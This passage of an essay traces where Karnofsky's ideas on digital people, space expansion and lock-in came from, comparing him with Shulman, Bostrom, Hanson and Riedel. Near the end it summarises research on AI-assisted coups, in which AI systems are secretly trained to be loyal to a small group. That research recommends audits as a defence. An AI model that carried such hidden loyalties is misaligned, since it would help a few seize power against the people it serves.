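These possibilities would strain ordinary principles of equality. If every digital mind had the same right to a basic income as a human, rapid copying could exhaust the budget or push the payment below what a human needs to survive. If digital minds had equal votes, the digital majority would control taxation and property law. A society could avoid these outcomes by favouring humans or restricting reproduction, but each option violates a principle that many people accept.

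Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some limits on digital minds could be fair if people would accept them for humans with the same powers. Parents who could have a baby every few minutes might have to post a bond to cover each child's needs. People who duplicated themselves might have to share their vote with the duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom also consider a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. If digital minds made the world rich enough, that share could still be very good for humans.

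Karnofsky's rule that anyone who makes a copy must guarantee its upkeep closely resembles the bond. He also expects digital people to become the dominant political force. But he mostly assumes that they would be like us. He does not discuss minds with a far greater capacity for happiness than ours, or work out how elections should treat copies.

The two works also treat short lives differently. Shulman and Bostrom warn that owners might constantly replace outdated minds with newer ones, causing enormous numbers of early deaths. If dying young is a serious loss, those minds would have an especially strong claim to life-extending resources. Karnofsky's option of a slow, cheap retirement would partly meet that claim, though he presents it mainly as a way to make people comfortable with temporary copying.

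Karnofsky does not name Shulman or this paper in the digital people post, the FAQ or the two sketches. He may well have known of the paper, because Shulman and Bostrom thank Beckstead and Muehlhauser for comments on it, and both are among the colleagues in Karnofsky's own acknowledgements. It is therefore plausible that some of the paper's ideas reached him, but this connection is not evidence that he used them.

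### *The Age of Em* as a rival source

Karnofsky does name Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) as the main inspiration for the digital people post. Hanson uses standard theories from physics, economics and other fields to predict what a society of brain emulations, or "ems", would be like. Karnofsky found the book fascinating but often too specific, and he doesn't expect a real digital society to resemble it much. He cites it for three of the points below.

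| Point in Karnofsky's posts | Source he gives | Earlier parallel in Shulman's work |
|---|---|---|
| Minds run thousands or millions of times faster than humans | *The Age of Em*, chapter 6 | 2020 paper, with the same range |
| Teams change speed so that each part of a project finishes on time | *The Age of Em*, chapter 17 | None in the 2010 or 2020 paper |
| Temporary copies retire to a slow, cheap life | *The Age of Em*, chapter 11 | 2010 paper, with deletion instead of retirement |
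| Many copies try to learn a skill, and the best one is the source of new copies | None | 2010 paper |
| Ending a copy is like losing a day's memories | None | 2010 paper, crediting Hanson |
| People who make copies must guarantee their upkeep | None | 2020 paper |

The blanks in the middle column are not clear evidence of Shulman's influence. Hanson also writes that ems regard ending a short-lived copy as choosing not to remember something. He expects employers to train one em and then copy it, and to want trainees to vary widely in performance, which would make sense if they kept only the best. Karnofsky writes that many of the ideas appear somewhere in science fiction or speculative non-fiction, and in the sketches he apologises for any unintentional plagiarism of science fiction.

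Shulman could still have influenced the post through Hanson. The book's first chapter lists a 2010 work by Shulman, almost certainly the superorganism paper, among earlier discussions of emulations. Hanson had already quoted that paper at length on his blog, including the passage about teaching copies by different methods. Some readers had thought he was slow to mention it. In a LessWrong post, *[link] Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, one of them was "mystified" that Hanson kept writing about the economics of uploads without citing a paper with many of the same ideas.

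An idea could therefore have passed from Shulman to Karnofsky through Hanson's book, but a reference list doesn't show which idea, if any, did. Hanson also influenced Shulman, who relied on Hanson's earlier work for the economics of copying and later, with Bostrom, cited *The Age of Em* on the cost of running minds faster. The comparison between deletion and lost memory goes back at least to Hanson's 1994 essay, so even if Karnofsky learned it from Shulman, Shulman had credited it to Hanson.

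## Space expansion and lock-in

A fast-growing population of digital people might eventually need more energy and metal than Earth could supply. Karnofsky thinks digital people could settle space much more easily than biological humans, because they could live anywhere a computer can run. The materials, energy and room that computers need are abundant throughout the galaxy.

He points readers to *Eternity in Six Hours* for the engineering. In that paper Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, Shulman's co-author from 2010, argue that about six hours of the sun's output could launch probes to every galaxy within reach. He cites Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* for the possible number of inhabitants, though he calls its estimates "extremely speculative". Bostrom estimated that each century of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses about 10^38 potential lives, nearly all of them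 simulated.

Karnofsky's own figure for how long it would take to fill the galaxy is about 1.4 billion years. He gets it by dividing the distance to the edge of the Milky Way by the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, and he expects the figure to be far too high. He doesn't assume that expansion would be good, especially if it prevented other forms of life from ever emerging.

### Aliens in hiding

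If a civilisation can fill the galaxy, it is odd that we see no sign that any has. One possible answer to this puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox, is that another species has already spread through the galaxy and is hiding from us, ready to stop us if we expand too far. That would undermine the first step of the series.

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky replies that such aliens would be leaving the energy of every star we can see untouched, or at least not taking it in any way we could detect. They could use that energy for whatever they wanted, including defence against species like ours. The footnote thanking Shulman comes just before the mention of defence, so Karnofsky may have added that point himself.

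The reply assumes almost nothing about what the aliens want, because more energy helps with nearly any goal, including stopping newcomers. Hidden aliens would have to care enough about the galaxy to police it, yet leave its stars alone. They might do so if they valued wilderness or had an energy source we don't recognise. Karnofsky still lists hidden aliens among the reasons our own expansion might never happen.

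Shulman's point therefore makes one objection less likely, but the first step would still hold without it. Karnofsky's preferred explanation for why we see no other intelligent life is that it is extremely rare, and he cites a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. If they are right, our species has already passed the hardest steps toward spreading through space. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would make Karnofsky much less confident, because whatever had stopped other species from spreading would probably stop us too.

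Karnofsky chose not to defend in depth the claim that space expansion will one day be feasible. Shulman had offered some support for it in a 2012 blog post, *Can catch-up growth take us to the stars?* He estimated that humanity could increase its research effort more than a hundredfold even if technology stayed near its current level. The gains would come from a larger population, poor countries catching up with rich ones, and giving most people the advantages that the best-endowed households have now.

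### Spreading first and spending later

When Karnofsky discusses rivals racing to multiply, he cites another post that Shulman published on the same day, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). In it, Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy, interesting lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. One might expect the Locusts to take nearly everything, because they devote no resources to happiness.

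Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians can behave like Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and pursue happiness afterwards. The only extra thing they need to carry is a set of instructions. A self-copying probe would already have to carry an AI, star maps and a large library of technology, and the instructions might add a billionth to that data. Since the probe also needs engines, fuel and factories, Shulman suggests that the instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light years behind, and chance events such as meteorite impacts would matter far more.

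If reachable space were infinite, even a speed disadvantage of one part in a trillion would be decisive. After a trillion trillion light years, the slower probes would be a trillion light years behind, and the faster ones would have surrounded them. But the universe is expanding, and more distant galaxies recede faster, so probes can reach only galaxies within a few billion light years, which is too short a distance for such a small disadvantage to add up.

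Hanson worried that competitors would burn the "cosmic commons", for example by dismantling solar systems for a slight gain in speed. Shulman accepts that the Eudaimonians would do some of this at first, when more speed would mean more resources for good lives later. As unclaimed galaxies ran out, extra speed would gain them less, and they could stop long before using up everything they had settled.

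A commenter on the post objected that this plan takes a lot of foresight and self-control. The reply, apparently Shulman's, was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. The instructions would still have to survive billions of years of copying. Shulman argued that computers can compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes, which makes significant mutation far rarer than in living things. This argument is his clearest earlier parallel to Karnofsky's account of lock-in, in which the same technique preserves a whole society.

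### How a society could stop changing

Many past rulers would have liked to keep their society as it was forever. In a November 2021 post on lock-in, Karnofsky asks why none of them succeeded and goes through the causes of change that technology could remove.

Societies change partly because rulers die, generations turn over and governments have a limited view of their own people. Advances in science might free both biological and digital people from ageing. A very productive population could quickly fill its territory, and then few or no newcomers would arrive. A ruler on a server could make many copies of himself to watch everyone else.

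Karnofsky also considers unintended disruptions, such as changes in climate or shortages. Digital people would need few resources, so they might avoid running short for billions of years. Another source of change he considers is people's wish for improvement. Most governments today don't want to freeze society, because they answer to people who want better lives. However, progress may slow as a society approaches the best it can do, and a government might then prefer to keep what it has.

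Some societies would still refuse lock-in, but Karnofsky argues that they would have to keep refusing, while a few years under a government that wanted it could make it permanent. If a society has a 1% chance each century of irreversibly choosing lock-in, the chance that it has done so after 10,000 years is 63%. Digital people running at a thousand times human speed would live through those 10,000 years in ten calendar years.

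This calculation assumes a constant risk, but a society could try to reduce that risk by making lock-in very hard to choose. Permanent safeguards would themselves be a kind of lock-in, though perhaps a good one. Karnofsky suggests that a mature civilisation could permanently protect basic rights or ensure that no dictator ever gains power.

To last for billions of years, a locked-in society would also have to reverse accidental changes. Digital error correction does this by keeping several copies of important data and using them to restore whatever has changed. With three copies, the two that still agree can correct the third. If each copy independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong between checks, the chance that at least two went wrong would be about 3 in a million, and more copies would reduce it further. Karnofsky extends the idea to people, suggesting that software could block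 a change of ruler or religion, or reset the whole community to an earlier state. Shulman's superorganism paper describes a milder version, in which inspectors are regularly restored.

Error correction fails if someone alters all the copies at once. The owner of a server can guard against the people living on it, but an outside enemy is harder to exclude. Karnofsky notes that after a long expansion the server might be light years from anyone who wanted to interfere. He still treats competition between societies as the one cause of change that technology might not remove.

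### The objection from competition

Hanson (2021) raised this problem in *Will tech help totalitarians?*, published the same day as the digital people post. A totalitarian government must pay for spies and censors, and it restricts useful news and contacts. Rivals that do neither will tend to outcompete it.

Hanson also thought Karnofsky pictured virtual worlds as a kind of afterlife, cut off from the work of sustaining them. He expected emulations to do nearly all the work, including building, powering and cooling the computers they run on. Most would have to work most of the time to survive. Resetting emulations to a version from generations ago would be "crazy expensive", because the old versions would know nothing about current equipment or organisations.

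Hanson made exceptions in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* He said he worries about a world government with no outside competition, and about places where defence is so much cheaper than attack that rulers can ignore outsiders. He thought a world government was more likely if most emulations lived in one or a few big cities.

A commenter under the post, evidently Karnofsky, replies that virtual environments would make lock-in much more worrying in exactly those conditions. The commenter adds that a full reset is an extreme case, since rulers could reset people's minds but keep the results of their research. That would reduce the drawback of resetting, although the workers would still have to learn how to use the results.

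In the November post, Karnofsky gives three reasons why competition might end. If AI made progress explosive, developing PASTA a few months before anyone else could be like having a technological lead of several centuries, and power on Earth might pass to whoever developed it first. The major powers might foresee that danger and negotiate a division of the galaxy, perhaps with a way to enforce it. Settlements in space might also be easier to defend than to attack.

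The early lead and the easily defended settlements closely match Hanson's exceptions. Hanson and Karnofsky therefore agree on much of what lock-in would require and differ mainly over how likely those conditions are, though neither gives much evidence for their view. The treaty reply adds the most to Hanson's list, but a treaty would have to hold for billions of years between powers that may develop at different speeds.

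Shulman's earlier work contains partial parallels to all three replies. In 2008 he had described a project that races ahead by copying its own engineers. In the superorganism paper, joint inspection teams enforce a treaty between hostile states. His work with Armstrong on arms control concerns the race to build AI rather than the settlement of space. The closest parallel on defence is in the comments on the 2012 post, where someone doubted that a civilisation could protect the systems it had settled. The commenter who replied, again apparently Shulman, mentioned the great distances between stars. The commenter conceded that the need for defence might prevent the owners from using a system's energy slowly over trillions of years, but said they could at least use it up quickly.

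These parallels are too general to show that Karnofsky took the replies from Shulman, and one passage in the superorganism paper counts against Karnofsky's argument. Karnofsky suggests that powers might leave one another alone because war would be risky and costly, whereas Shulman had argued that the threat of retaliation would deter a superorganism much less.

### Three long-run futures

Karnofsky's conclusion holds even if competition continues. In one future, which he calls "full discretionary lock-in", a government or coalition fixes whatever features of its society it likes. In another, military competition continues but has predictable results. It favours the most ambitious, productive and aggressive digital people, until beings that do little except pursue resources fill most of the galaxy. In the third, "true dynamism", the future stays open, perhaps because people deliberately prevented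 the other two outcomes.

He argues that if events this century determine which of these futures we get, there is a good case for calling it the most important century of all time, even if the result is true dynamism. This is harder to accept for true dynamism than for the others, because if the future stays open, people in a later century could still choose lock-in, and their choice might matter more than ours. This century would be decisive only if it also made the openness last.

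Shulman's 2012 post offers some hope about the competitive future. Civilisations that behave like Locusts during the race need not share the Locusts' values, because they can keep other goals and act on them later. However, this requires the race to end. If settled systems remained under threat, the Eudaimonians might have to keep devoting resources to defence.

The post also suggests a form of lock-in that requires fewer resources than the one Hanson attacked. Shulman's probes preserve their makers' goals as stored instructions, which take almost nothing to carry. Karnofsky's example is a ruler who controls a population of digital people, and the necessary spies and resets could use a lot of resources. Hanson's objection is therefore much stronger against a frozen society than against machines with fixed goals.

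### Riedel's notes and later work

Karnofsky does not credit the lock-in argument to Shulman. For the claim about error correction, he cites informal notes by Jess Riedel, a physicist then working at Open Philanthropy, who argued that the technique could make a society extremely stable. Karnofsky regretted having no in-depth technical report on lock-in of the kind he had for economic growth.

In the collected volume from Cold Takes, the digital people post still ends its passage on lock-in with a link to Riedel's notes. The web version instead has a "December 2022 update" that links to further analysis without naming it. That analysis is very probably *AGI and Lock-In*, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) posted on 29 October. The subject and date fit, and Riedel is one of the authors.

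*AGI and Lock-In* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can, would make it possible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values perfectly, far into the future. It also argues that institutions run by AGI could competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The second claim addresses a limit of error correction, which can protect a constitution's text but can't apply it to new situations. Human officials have to do that, and each generation may read the text differently. AGI systems could keep the same understanding of it and enforce it themselves. An institution run this way would still need protection from rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could have this if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up, an arrangement similar to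 Karnofsky's negotiated settlement.

The paper came out more than a year after the digital people post, so it cannot be a source for the 2021 text. Finnveden and colleagues write that Finnveden was the lead author, that parts of the paper began as an unfinished report by Riedel at Open Philanthropy, and that Shulman "contributed many of the ideas", so Shulman had thought a good deal about lock-in by 2022. He may have discussed it with Riedel or Karnofsky before the series, but Finnveden and colleagues don't say when he contributed his ideas.

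Later work examines how someone could gain enough power to impose lock-in. A research agenda on LessWrong, *Here Are The Pathways*, draws on 2025 work by Davidson and colleagues about coups that use AI. Coup plotters have usually needed soldiers and officials to obey them, but AI systems could do much of the work those people do. The systems might be openly loyal to a leader, or someone might secretly train them to serve a small group. The agenda recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and securing their training process. A coup in one country would not remove its foreign rivals, so Hanson's objection would still apply unless that country was already far ahead or the others had agreed not to interfere.

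In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) is more concerned with what would become permanent. He previously argued against the idea that we live at the most influential time, but he now thinks AGI-run institutions are one of several ways this century's choices could have lasting effects. He also argues that a future without any obvious catastrophe could fall far short of the best one, because its value may depend on many factors multiplied together. If there were ten such factors and a society achieved 80% of the ideal on each, it would reach only about 11% of the possible value (0.8^10). On that view, even a free and prosperous society could lose a great deal by locking in its institutions too early.
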